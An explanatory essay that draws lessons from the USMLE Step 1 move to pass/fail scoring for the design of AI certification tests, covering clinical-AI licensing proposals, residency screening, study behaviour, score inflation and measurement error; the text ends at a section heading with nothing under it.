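# What the reform of medical licensing exams shows about training AI systems to pass certification tests

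## What are licensing exams and AI certification tests?

A licensing exam is a test that people must pass before a government allows them to practise a profession. Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of three exams called Steps. Similarly, the result of an AI certification test would determine whether, or on what terms, a company may sell an AI system or a hospital may use it. Some governments have begun to require AI testing by law, and one proposal would have AI systems take the medical exams.

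Step 1 of the USMLE covers basic medical science. Its owners built it to help decide who may hold a licence, but the hospitals that train new doctors began using the scores to rank applicants, and students reorganised their studies around the exam. Since January 2022, candidates who pass have been told only that they passed. AI developers also prepare their models for tests, so the history of Step 1 is useful to anyone designing a test for AI.

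### The three Steps

The Federation of State Medical Boards and NBME, a non-profit that develops exams for the health professions, own the USMLE. State medical boards, not the owners, issue licences, and they treat a USMLE result as one piece of evidence among several. USMLE's *2026 Bulletin of Information* (2025) limits Step 1 and Step 2 CK (Clinical Knowledge) to students and graduates of recognised medical schools. Step 3 candidates must hold a medical degree, and the owners recommend that they first complete, or nearly complete, a year of supervised hospital training. So a pass gives a state board evidence about the knowledge of someone whom teachers have already observed for years.

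*Passing the USMLE*, a guide from the test-preparation company Kaplan, places Step 1 after the second year of medical school. Students typically must pass it before starting their main clinical placements in the third year. A good Step 2 CK score then helps them compete for residency, the supervised specialist training that follows medical school. They usually take Step 3 towards the end of their first residency year.

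| | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Basic science behind health, disease and treatment | Clinical knowledge for care under supervision | Knowledge for practice without supervision |
| Format | About 280 multiple-choice questions in one day | About 318 multiple-choice questions in one day | About 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 simulated cases over two days |
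| What a passing candidate receives | "Pass" | A score from 1 to 300 | A score from 1 to 300 |
| Pass mark | 196 on the old numeric scale | 218 | 200 |
| Recent median, US and Canadian schools | No published figure since the 2022 change | 250 | About 228 |

### Pass marks and rankings

A candidate passes by scoring at or above the pass mark, whatever anyone else scores. A committee sets each USMLE pass mark at a level of proficiency, and no fixed share of candidates has to fail, according to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*. Candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the questions correctly. When the committee reviews a pass mark, it considers exercises in which three separate groups of physicians judge the exam's content, surveys of people with a stake in the exam, trends in candidates' performance, and the precision of the scores (USMLE, 2021). The trends give other candidates'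 results some influence on the pass mark, but the committee is still judging how much a doctor needs to know. In its June 2025 review, the committee raised the Step 2 CK pass mark from 214 to 218 (USMLE, *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025*, 2025).

Ranking use means ordering candidates against each other. The sample candidate in USMLE's *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026) scores 219 and passes by one point, on an exam with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 15. A state board treats that score as a pass, the same as a 270, but a residency director sorting applications sees the two scores as far apart. In USMLE's percentile table (2024), about 4% of first-time takers from US and Canadian schools score below 220, while 95% score below 270.

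Ranking candidates also requires more precise scores than deciding who passes. The USMLE's owners put the standard error of the difference between two Step 2 CK scores at about 8 points, and treat two candidates as likely to differ in proficiency once their scores are two standard errors, or 16 points, apart. Near the middle of the scale, a rise from 242 to 258 moves a candidate from roughly the 30th percentile to roughly the 70th, yet any smaller gap could easily be noise. In the same guidelines, the owners tell selectors not to base decisions on small score differences alone. For pass/fail decisions, this imprecision matters only near the pass mark. The sample candidate with 219 would score between 211 and 227 about two times in three on a fresh set of questions, and could well fail.

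The exam's owners stopped giving Step 1 scores to passing candidates with the stated aim of reducing the emphasis on "secondary uses", chiefly the ranking of residency applicants. The exam still produces a measurement. Candidates who fail see how far below the passing standard they fell, and NBME's *Commonly Asked Questions Enhanced USMLE School Score Reports* (2022) scheduled further Step 1 reports for medical schools after the change. But the scale is becoming less visible to the public. According to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*, future reviews of the Step 1 standard will not give it as a three-digit number.

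### From benchmark to certification test

AI developers and researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models on the same tasks. MedQA is a well-known medical benchmark with questions derived from the USMLE. The review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* reports that o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 96% of them correctly, and that language models now routinely beat human performance on medical licensing exams. That 96% is not a USMLE score, since the exam's eligibility rules do not allow software to register. The exam's owners also keep the live questions confidential and treat memorising and reconstructing them as a breach of copyright.

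Tests can influence a model while developers are still making it. In pretraining, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Most of a model's general knowledge, including its medical knowledge, comes from this stage. The resulting model continues text well but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's skills and conduct. The developer may train it on examples of good answers, have people or other models compare pairs of answers and reinforce the better ones, or give it problems with checkable solutions and reward successful attempts. Throughout both stages, developers run benchmarks on successive intermediate versions and use the results to decide what to do next.

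A benchmark becomes a certification test when somebody attaches a consequence to the result. Today a poor score on MedQA might hurt a developer's reputation and perhaps drive away some customers. If a regulator ruled that no model scoring below 90% on MedQA could take patients' histories, the same questions would become a certification test. The developer would then have a much stronger reason to gain the last few points below 90% and not much reason to gain any above it. The regulator would also have to say which version of the system the result covers and how long it stays valid, questions that hardly arise for a benchmark in a research paper. A large buyer can create a similar effect without any law by refusing to consider models below a certain score.

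### Two proposals to license clinical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently regulates medical AI as a medical device. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) note in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. They argue that this framework fits poorly when a single generative model can work across many areas of medicine, and that regulators should license such systems roughly as they license clinicians.

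Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health economics institute where Bressman is a senior fellow, has published the proposal's comparison of the two kinds of licence. Instead of a degree and board exams, an AI system would undergo technical validation in predefined competencies, termed "AI national board examinations" in the proposal. Instead of residency, it would go through a supervised pilot at accredited health systems. The licence would list the functions the system may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and each hospital's AI committee could then narrow that list. Every year the system would undergo updated benchmark tests, and a board would review its clinical performance. The board could put the system on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would keep a public database of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and the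 institution would be liable for restricted or higher-risk uses, and the developer would become liable as the system acted more autonomously.

*FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025) describes a scheme in which a developer would obtain a licence for the base model, whose exam performance would have to meet minimum thresholds in each area of practice.

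Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific plan in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. It covers AI systems that act with little or no human supervision, which they want because the United States is short of doctors. In a Penn LDI interview, Bergman gave the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three USMLE Steps, and take any relevant specialty board exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, with human clinicians reviewing its cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. After that, it would receive a licence limited to certain tasks in that clinic and renewable every year or two. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. A new federal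 Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers, would run the licensing scheme, and its certificates would be binding on the states.

In both plans, the written test is only the first step. *Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026) similarly distinguishes correct answers from clinical judgement under professional responsibility. The plans differ on what should be licensed. Bressman's group would license the base model and leave hospitals to vet it locally. Bergman would license a system for one setting, and criticises a recent White House plan to review models before release, arguing that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The choice affects developers because, if the base model is licensed, everything other companies later build from it depends on one exam result.

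### The trouble with a median

Bergman's exam requirement is a ranking standard, unlike a pass mark, which every candidate could clear by knowing enough. About half of any group falls below its median. On Step 2 CK, the pass mark is 218 and the median is about 250, roughly two standard deviations higher. A regulator might reasonably want a wider margin from an AI system on the part of the assessment that can be measured, because a newly qualified doctor who scores 219 has also spent years with patients and teachers, and an AI system has not.

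A median also changes over time. The mean Step 2 CK score among first-time takers from US and Canadian schools was 247 in 2021–22, 249 in 2023–24 and 250 in the year to June 2025. If that drift continues, an AI system that has not changed could fall below the median at renewal because medical students had become better at the exam. Somebody would also have to decide which test takers to include in the median. The USMLE's published percentiles leave out graduates of medical schools outside the US and Canada, who pass less often. Kaplan gives Step 1 pass rates for 2025 of 91% for candidates from US schools and 72% for the rest. Including everyone would probably lower the median.

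Outsiders cannot apply the rule to Step 1, because the last published mean, 231, dates from 2021, and the exam's owners advise against comparing individual scores more than three or four years apart. The owners could presumably calculate a current median and give it to a federal office in confidence, or the office could require only a pass on Step 1. Either way, patients and competing developers could not check the comparison. Bergman's plan would revive for AI systems a use of Step 1 scores that the exam's owners had just ended for people.

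On present evidence, the USMLE requirement might not exclude many systems. If the strongest models already outscore most human candidates, certification would depend mainly on the supervised period.

### Which AI tests have force today

Neither proposal is law, and as of December 2026 few AI tests have a shared pass mark and a legal consequence, as licensing exams do. China's registration process for public chatbots comes close because it uses numerical test thresholds. AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on safety, is voluntary.

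In American medicine, FDA clearance has legal force, but as of 2024 the agency had not cleared any device that uses a large language model. Some states have authorised clinical AI in other ways. Utah, for example, allows AI to prescribe some drugs. According to a Penn LDI commentary on AI systems that refill prescriptions, such authority has until now required years of education, supervised training, standardised testing and a licence. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would have states license clinical AI by role, with separate categories for systems that inform and systems that act autonomously.

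For AI in general, the European Union has the most developed rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* explains that these duties are binding, but the code of practice that helps companies show compliance is voluntary. The part of the Act that most resembles certification is the conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. The high-risk rules have been delayed until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards, without which assessors have few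 definite criteria for judging a system.

American states have so far concentrated on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how California's law relies on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These audits are legally required but not much like an exam. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that they confirm whether companies comply with their own standards, so two developers could both pass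 with quite different limits on what their models may do.

In July 2026 DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois act as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. It also reported on a draft federal bill that would have the government license the organisations that perform such audits, and on a Virginia law that orders a study of the same idea. The White House plan that Bergman criticised is for voluntary federal review of some powerful models before release.

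### How the roles compare

In medical education, the school sets the curriculum and the student decides how to study, and these choices can conflict. An AI developer makes both kinds of choice. It selects the training data, much as a school chooses its courses, and it decides which exercises to use and how long to spend on them, as a student does before an exam. A model cannot skip a lecture to work through practice questions, but its developer can make the equivalent decision for it. If a certification test distorts preparation, the distortion will therefore be in the developer's training decisions, which are usually harder for outsiders to see than a half-empty lecture hall. A medical school also has its own reasons to want graduates who know more than the exam covers. Developers have similar reasons, since customers notice a model that is good only at tests, but no separate institution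 fills the school's role.

A hospital choosing between AI systems is in much the same position as a residency director choosing between applicants, and will want to see scores. A regulator that only needs to know whether a system is good enough is closer to a state medical board, for which a pass-or-fail result is enough.

The parallel between licensing exams and AI certification tests is weakest when it comes to the candidate. The USMLE's owners allow four attempts at each Step, generally forbid anyone who has passed from retaking it, and prohibit people from taking the exam just to see what it is like. A developer can run a public benchmark on every intermediate version of a model, as often as it can pay for the computing. A doctor is also one person throughout a career, while a clinical AI product may combine one company's base model, another's adjustments and a third's add-ons, any of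 which can change after the test. Bressman's group proposes yearly retesting partly because of such changes, but retesting does not settle which of the three companies is the candidate.

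## What did scored Step 1 do to students and medical schools?

From the first USMLE in 1992 until 2022, every Step 1 candidate received a three-digit score, although state medical boards needed only a pass or a fail. In 1990, NBME wrote that it gave numerical scores on the exams that preceded the USMLE only so that examinees could compare their performance with the passing score (Cortes-Penfield, Khazanchi and Talmon, *Educational and Personal Opportunity Costs of Medical Student Preparation*, 2020). The exam's design suited that purpose. According to USMLE's report on a 2019 scoring conference, the test's developers aimed for the greatest precision at the pass mark, and ranking was not a major consideration when they chose the scale.

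### How the score came to rank applicants

Applying for residency used to be laborious because most programmes had their own forms, which applicants had to request one by one. Students applied to a median of only 12 programmes, according to *Application Fever* (Carmody, Rosman and Carlson, 2021). From 1996 the Electronic Residency Application Service let applicants send one application to as many programmes as they could pay for. Applicants had also begun to outnumber positions, and 1992 was the last year with places to spare. By 2020 the average graduate of an American medical school applied to 70 programmes, and the average graduate of a foreign school to 139.

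The shortage of places cannot explain the whole increase in applications. The ratio of positions to applicants had been fairly stable since the 1990s, and about 93% of seniors at American schools still found a place. *Application Fever* compares the applicants' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever everyone else does, an applicant who sends ten more applications gains a small advantage over an otherwise identical applicant who does not. So everyone sends more, the advantage disappears, and the number of places stays the same.

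The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) pairs applicants with residency places. In its survey of the directors of participating programmes (NRMP, 2018), the average programme received 904 applications for 7 positions. Reading each application for ten minutes would take about 150 hours. The average programme invited 121 applicants to interview, so directors had to reject most applicants based on their written applications alone.

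At the same time, school grades were becoming less useful for comparing applicants. Many schools had replaced letter grades or honours with pass/fail grading, partly to protect students' wellbeing and partly out of concern about bias. *Who to Interview?* counted 42 schools, or 31%, with two-tier grading in the basic sciences. Directors could hardly compare a "pass" from one school with an "honours" from another. They also received a letter from each school summarising the student's record, but schools had an interest in presenting their own students well. Only 2% of schools fully followed the recommended format for the letter's comparative data.

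Step 1 scores gave programmes an easy way to solve this problem. Nearly every applicant had a score by the time programmes were choosing whom to interview. In a report on match outcomes, NRMP described the score as the only qualification "universally available" at that stage. USMLE scores were also the only numbers on a common scale that directors could use to sort applications in the electronic system.

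In the 2018 survey, 94% of the directors who responded cited Step 1 as a factor in deciding whom to interview, more than any other factor, and 64% used a target score. A standardised screening process eliminated 48% of applications at the average programme. Only about 29% of directors responded, so these shares are approximate. *The US Residency Selection Process After the United States Medical Licensing Examination* reports slightly lower figures from the same organisation's 2020 survey, in which 90% cited Step 1 and 55% used a target score. Competitive specialties relied on the score more heavily. In a separate survey, 77% of neurosurgery directors had always screened applicants with it.

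The directors thought other factors were a better guide to a future colleague than Step 1. When NRMP asked them to rate each factor from 1 to 5, Step 1 averaged 4.1, below letters of recommendation in the specialty (4.2) and evidence of professionalism (4.5). Once they had met the applicants, they relied mainly on interviews. In drawing up their final rankings, 96% cited interactions with faculty, while 78% cited Step 1. The score had its greatest influence at the first stage, because it was a convenient way to sort 904 applications and professionalism was not.

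Many participants at the 2019 conference acknowledged that the controversy might not have existed if directors had given USMLE scores a weight of 10%, or even 25%. When a director applies a cut-off, the score has a weight of 100%, and an applicant one point below the line loses the chance to show anything else.

Cut-offs were also far above the pass mark. Kathryn Andolsek, an assistant dean at Duke University, said they were frequently 220 to 240, and higher in competitive specialties, according to Slivkoff's notes on a 2019 webinar, *Stepping Beyond the Step 1 Climate*. The pass mark was then 194. American seniors who matched in their preferred specialty had a mean score of 234, according to *Red Flags, Geography, Exam Scores, and Other Factors Used by Program Directors*. Most students at American schools could expect to pass, and the sensible aim was to score as high as possible.

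### The parallel curriculum

*Study Behaviors and USMLE Step 1 Performance* (2017) gives the most detailed account of how students prepared. Burk-Rafel, Santen and Purkiss surveyed University of Michigan students who had taken Step 1 in 2014 or 2015, and 274 of 332 replied. Of these, 77% had begun studying for it during their preclinical courses. The school then gave students a period without classes, in which they studied for an average of 11 hours a day over 35 days. By the end, the average student had answered 3,597 practice questions, about 13 times as many as today's exam contains, and had read a 700-page review book twice.

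Almost none of this material came from the university. More than 99% of respondents used the same commercial review book and question bank, while 18% used notes or recordings from their own lectures. Burk-Rafel and colleagues called this a "parallel" curriculum, which students directed themselves alongside the official one.

A question bank imitates the exam. The student reads a short description of a patient, chooses an answer, and then reads why it was right or wrong. This is a good way to learn medicine, since recalling a fact helps people remember it and the cases connect basic science with disease. The student also learns how exam questions are usually worded and which details tend to matter, so a higher score could reflect either kind of learning.

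Burk-Rafel and colleagues also tested which study habits were associated with higher scores, after adjusting for students' medical school admission test results, preclinical marks and target scores. Starting early was associated with about 4 extra points, another complete reading of the review book with about 2, and every 286 new practice questions with 1. They found no association between scores and hours studied per day or the length of the protected period. These are correlations from one school, and students who did not reply had scored 12 points lower on average. Still, a student could reasonably conclude that another thousand questions might be worth 3 or 4 points, perhaps enough to clear a cut-off.

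"Parallel" is a fair description, because most students did not abandon their courses. About 90% of the Michigan respondents said coursework had been their main focus during the academic year. *The Double-Edged Sword of Third-Party Resources*, a review of research on commercial study tools, also concludes that preclinical students generally use these tools to supplement their school's teaching. At the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC), where Cortes-Penfield and colleagues ran their survey, 49% of students said they had spent less than a fifth of their study time specifically on Step 1.

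David Chen and five co-authors went further in a 2019 commentary in *Academic Medicine*, arguing that commercial preparation materials had become the de facto national curriculum and that the resulting "Step 1 climate" damaged relations between students and teachers. Chen was a medical student at the University of Washington, and the commentary draws on experience, without survey data. In the webinar that Slivkoff summarised, Chen said he had hoped to learn about inequalities in health care but found that classmates tended to ignore such material, even when a lecturer covered it, because it was not on Step 1.

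Schools accommodated the exam as well. Michigan's alumni association bought the review book for every student. A dean at UNMC (2019) acknowledged that Step 1 was still largely a test of factual knowledge, but said the school gave students six weeks off to prepare for it and paid for their access to a commercial question bank. The dean also wrote that the "best scenario" would have been for the school's new curriculum to raise Step 1 scores. A school in that position has little choice, because if it refuses to help, its students will probably buy the same materials themselves and compete with students from schools that did help. At the 2019 conference, USMLE recorded schools' concern that the focus on scores limited their ability to make meaningful changes to their courses.

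After the medical school at the University of California, San Diego moved to pass/fail grades, students did worse on its own preclinical exams, but their Step 1 scores did not change, according to *Evaluating a grading change at UCSD school of medicine*. One explanation is that students put less effort into the school's exams, where their exact mark no longer mattered, and kept working for Step 1, where it did. The finding also casts doubt on the idea that school exams and Step 1 measured much the same learning, since scores fell on only one of them.

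### What students gave up

In spring 2020, Cortes-Penfield and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to 388 UNMC students who had taken Step 1, to measure what they had given up to prepare for it. The 211 who replied reported which parts of the preclinical course they had skipped to study and which voluntary activities they had turned down.

| Activity | Students who skipped or declined some of it to study for Step 1 |
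|---|---|
| Lectures | 44% |
| Sessions on ethics, health policy or bias and disparities | 37% |
| Clinical skills sessions | 22% |
| Sessions with real patients, their families or actors playing patients | 9% |
| Research projects | 53% |
| Voluntary patient care, such as student-run clinics | 45% |
| Community service | 39% |
| Leadership or health care advocacy | 38% |

The paper's abstract gives 28% for clinical skills, but the counts in its results table, 44 students out of 202, come to 22%, so 22% is the better figure. Most of the skipping was modest. Only 18% of students had missed more than 20 lectures, and more than half of those who skipped ethics or policy sessions missed five or fewer. The figures could be too low, because a student who answers practice questions during a lecture counts as having attended.

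Cortes-Penfield and colleagues found no significant link between scores and skipping any of the four kinds of session. Weekly study hours and money spent on preparation, which averaged $678, weren't significantly linked to scores either. The only sacrifice associated with higher scores was turning down community service. The extra study may still have helped, because struggling students may be the ones who skip lectures to catch up, which would hide any benefit. The questionnaire also recorded scores only in ten-point bands. But the results don't support the idea that the sacrifices were worthwhile, and when students compete for rank, extra work by everyone can leave the ranking much the same.

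In a larger survey, *Medical Student Attitudes toward USMLE Step 1 and Health Systems Science*, Carmody, Green and colleagues (2020) questioned students at 19 American medical schools between March and July 2019. Schools had been adding health systems science, the study of how the health system works rather than the biology of disease, to courses that were already full. Of the 2,856 respondents, 87% agreed that doing well on Step 1 was their top priority, and 56% disagreed that studying for it improved their engagement with the curriculum. Most thought health systems science was important but did not think that studying for Step 1 helped them learn it. Only 23.5% of the invited students responded, and those with strong feelings about the exam may have been more likely to do so.

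The same students said they were more motivated to study a topic if it was on the exam, counted towards a course grade, was a priority for residency directors, or would make them better doctors. This suggests that they had some interest in untested subjects. But their time was limited, and the exam gave them a strong reason to spend it on tested ones.

Falling lecture attendance is limited evidence of Step 1's effect. The share of second-year students who said they attended lectures in person often or most of the time fell from 52.3% in 2015 to 47.3% in 2017, according to *Study of Live Lecture Attendance, Student Perceptions and Expectations* (Emahiser, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). Some of the absent students were no doubt answering practice questions, but others could have been watching recorded lectures at home. The Nebraska figures are more useful because students there gave Step 1 as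 the reason.

Preparation also affected students' lives outside their courses. At UNMC, 79% said that it had caused burnout and 61% that it had caused persistent or overwhelming anxiety or depression. Just over a quarter reported driving while impaired by fatigue, and 6% said that fatigue had compromised care they gave to a patient. It is uncertain how much of this was due to Step 1, because medical students had many other reasons to be exhausted and the survey had no comparison group. The students also answered soon after the exam's owners announced that scores would end, when criticism of the old system was common.

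### What students thought the exam taught them

Some students defended the exam. When Cortes-Penfield and colleagues invited open comments on the drawbacks and value of Step 1 study, 44 students gave relevant answers. The most common theme, with 13 comments, was that the study had been important preparation for clinical work. One student wrote that the score had forced them to study more deeply than they would have for a pass/fail exam, and that this left them far better prepared for the wards. Another valued the exam for showing which parts of basic science mattered to medicine, something that lecturers who were not doctors did not always know.

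Others had the opposite experience. One student near the top of the class regretted memorising intricate details instead of concentrating on the anatomy and physiology needed to care for patients. Twelve comments described Step 1 study as a barrier to becoming a good doctor or the exam as a poor measure of clinical potential. Another twelve were complaints that the school's curriculum had got in the way of Step 1.

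The researchers also asked all respondents how their training would have turned out if they had focused less on Step 1, leaving aside its importance for residency. Of the respondents, 46% thought the quality would probably or definitely have been better, 42% thought it would have been much the same, and 13% thought it would have been worse. Those who thought it would have been worse tended to have the highest scores. Cortes-Penfield and colleagues suggest that high scorers remembered the experience more fondly, or had more time and money and fewer outside worries while preparing. A simpler possibility is that they had learned the most.

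### Did students learn more, or did scores inflate?

The mean Step 1 score rose from 200 in 1993 to 230 in 2018. The standard deviation on the original scale was 20 points, so the average student in 2018 would have outscored roughly 93% of the students who took the exam in 1993. Half of the rise had happened by 2000, when the mean had reached 215, according to *A peek inside the USMLE sausage factory* (2019), from the blog The Sheriff of Sodium. J. Bryan Carmody, a paediatrician and prominent critic of the scored exam, writes the blog and also co-wrote *Application Fever* and the 19-school survey.

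Two well-known generalisations describe the problems with attaching rewards to a number. In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law began as a remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. People now usually quote a later paraphrase, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure.

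For Step 1, Campbell's law applies to the skipped ethics sessions and the schools' fear of changing their courses. Goodhart's law concerns whether a score of 230 in 2018 meant what it would have meant in 1993. Neither law gives the size of the effect, so researchers have to measure how much of a rise is score inflation, meaning a gain in scores larger than the gain in the ability that the test measures.

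Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, developed a way to check whether rising test scores in American schools reflect real learning. If children have become better at mathematics, they should do better on any reasonable mathematics test, including one they haven't prepared for. Koretz compares gains on a test that has consequences with gains on a second test of the same subject that has few or none, often called an audit test. If scores rise much more on the first test than on the second, a good part of the gain is probably specific to the first.

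In a 1991 study, Koretz, Robert Linn, Stephen Dunbar and Lorrie Shepard applied this method to third-grade mathematics in a large school district. The district had used one commercial test until 1986, then switched to a competitor's. Average results immediately fell by about half a school year, then climbed back to roughly the old level over the next few years. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test, without warning, to a sample of classes. The children scored about half a school year below what third-graders had scored on it in 1986. Teachers and pupils had become better at whichever test the district was using, and the skill did not carry over well to the other one.

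Later Koretz and Sheila Barron examined Kentucky, where the state rewarded or penalised schools according to their results. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations on the state's test, but by less than 0.2 on a national test with no consequences for schools. Some of the gap could be legitimate, because the two tests did not cover identical material and a state may reasonably want its schools to concentrate on its own curriculum, but a gain more than three times as large is hard to explain that way.

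No such check exists for Step 1. It would require a second test of basic medical science, with no consequences for the students, given to representative groups in both the 1990s and the 2010s, and it is too late to test the earlier group. The obvious substitutes are unsuitable. Step 2 CK scores rose too, but residency directors also used those scores, and students prepared for that exam with similar commercial materials. NBME sold practice versions of Step 1, but students took them as part of their preparation. Giving an old version of Step 1 to recent students would not help much either, because students who had practiced on thousands of questions in the same style would be just as well prepared for it.

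Without an audit, the argument relies on plausibility. Carmody concluded in 2019 that students were no smarter than those of 10 or 20 years earlier, only under more pressure. The Sheriff of Sodium's *On the Flynn Effect and Merit in Medicine* (2022) develops the case mainly with Step 2 CK. It compares rising USMLE scores to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, and argues that the USMLE rise is much easier to explain because people study for the exam and the stakes have grown. Carmody points out that the average recent candidate would have scored at about the 99th percentile in 1994, yet nobody claims that medical care is now exceptionally good.

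The argument about pressure is convincing, but it does not show that scores were inflated, because students who work harder under pressure may really learn more. The point about medical care is also weaker than it sounds. The quality of care depends on many things besides what doctors knew at the end of their second year, and a modest improvement from better-informed graduates would be hard to detect.

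Koretz distinguishes several ways of raising scores. Some gains come from studying longer or using better methods, and these are real. Others come from moving time away from material that the test leaves out. A third kind comes from practising features peculiar to the test, such as its usual phrasings, and disappears in any other setting. The Step 1 record probably includes all three. Students who answered 3,600 questions about disease must have learned a good deal about it, and some said they had. They also took time from ethics and clinical skills. In the Michigan data, practice with exam-style questions was associated with higher scores but hours of study were not, which could reflect either better learning or more familiarity with the exam.

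Whether the second kind of gain counts as inflation depends on what the score is used for. A student who drops health policy to study biochemistry does know more biochemistry, so a licensing board that wants evidence about basic science can take the higher score at face value. But a residency director who treats the same score as a sign of a generally better applicant will be misled, because the student raised it partly by neglecting other things a good doctor needs.

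The USMLE committee also raised the pass mark, from 176 in 1992 to 194 by 2018. In 1992, 85% of candidates from American and Canadian schools passed, and from 1997 onwards the pass rate stayed between 90% and 96%. The Sheriff of Sodium argues that the committee raised the mark to keep up with students' scores, so that the pass rate stayed at a level medical schools and boards would accept. The official account is that the committee was judging how much a new doctor needs to know. Which account matters more depends partly on how much of the rise in scores was inflation. If students really knew more, the higher pass mark required new doctors to know more. But if they had mostly become better at taking the exam, a candidate who barely passed with 194 in 2018 may have known no more medicine than one who barely passed with 176 in 1992.

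## Why was Step 1 made pass/fail, and who objected?

The USMLE's owners had considered numeric scoring three times before 2019. When they chose a three-digit scale in the early 1990s, they knew people might use the scores for more than licensing. In a 1998 survey, examinees wanted to see their own numeric scores but wanted schools and residency directors to see only a pass or a fail. The owners found no basis for changing the policy. A review in 2007–08 also made no recommendation on scores, largely because the exam was already changing in many other ways, according to USMLE.

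In March 2019 the owners and three other medical organisations held the Invitational Conference on USMLE Scoring (InCUS) in Philadelphia. About 45 guests attended, including students, residency directors, deans, and members of state medical boards and the public. The organisers' report recommended considering "changes such as pass/fail scoring". Thousands of people and organisations then sent comments, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which co-sponsored the conference. On 12 February 2020 the owners announced that Step 1 would become pass/fail. Peter Katsufrakis, then head of NBME, said in the announcement that "continuation of the status quo was not the best way forward" (USMLE, 2020). USMLE's *Step 1 pass/fail score reporting implementation date* (2021) set the start for 26 January 2022. Candidates who had already taken the exam kept their scores.

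The case for the change had several parts, and the evidence for some was much better than for others.

### Precision at the pass mark

A question best measures candidates who have a middling chance of answering it correctly, since nearly all strong candidates get an easy question right and nearly all weak ones get a hard question wrong. An exam like Step 1, which was built to be precise at the pass mark, therefore tends to be less precise at ranking strong candidates.

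The usual measure of this imprecision is the standard error of measurement, which describes how much one person's score would vary if they retook the exam many times with different questions on similar material. USMLE's guidelines gave it as 6 points for Step 1, according to The Health Care Blog. About two thirds of a candidate's scores would be within 6 points of their true level, and about 95% within 12. A score of 240 is therefore consistent with a true level from 228 to 252.

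A comparison of two candidates includes the errors in both scores. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the standard error of the difference is:

√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points

Under the exam owners' rule of two standard errors, two Step 1 scores had to differ by about 17 points before the gap was likely to reflect a real difference. Two people who knew the same amount of basic science would score at least 8 points apart about a third of the time. Yet a residency program director with a cut-off of 235 would consider an applicant who scored 240 and reject one who scored 232.

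Measurement error also puts some applicants on the wrong side of a cut-off. If the cut-off is 240, an applicant whose true level is 242 will miss it about 37% of the time, and one whose true level is 236 will reach it about 25% of the time. The licensing decision is much more reliable. A candidate with a true level of 230, the average score in 2018, was six standard errors above the pass mark of 194 and would almost never have failed by chance.

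The precision argument has limits, though. Scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so a 40-point gap between two applicants was almost certainly real, and the scores were precise enough for a director who wanted only to sort applicants roughly by their knowledge of basic science. Imprecision also doesn't explain why Step 1 lost its score while Step 2 CK kept one, because USMLE puts the standard error for Step 2 CK at about 5 points, only slightly better than Step 1's.

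### Using a licensing exam for selection

*The US Residency Selection Process After the United States Medical Licensing Examination* argues that the exam's pass/fail standard was valid and defensible, but that using scores to sort applicants was not. The committee reviewed the pass mark, but no comparable process had established that an applicant who scored 250 would make a better resident than one who scored 235. Kathryn Andolsek, the Duke assistant dean, told AAMC that sorting applicants by score was "like using a mammogram to screen for prostate cancer".

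That comparison is too harsh, because scores did help predict how residents would do on board exams, the later tests for specialty certification. For example, orthopaedic residents with low scores on Step 1 and Step 2 CK were significantly more likely to fail the first part of their board exam. *The Changing Landscape of Pediatric Cardiology Fellowship Applications* explains that directors cared because the body that accredits residency programmes tracks how many of their graduates pass. The evidence that scores predicted work with patients was much weaker. Cortes-Penfield and colleagues noted that few studies had compared Step 1 scores with clinical performance in residency, and that most of those had found no association.

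However, a director trying to avoid board failures needs to know who scored low and has little use for a ranking of everyone else. One suggestion at InCUS was to replace the numeric score with a single cut-off that would identify candidates at risk of failing board certification. Directors would have kept the information best supported by evidence, but they could not have told a 240 from a 250.

### Curriculum and wellbeing

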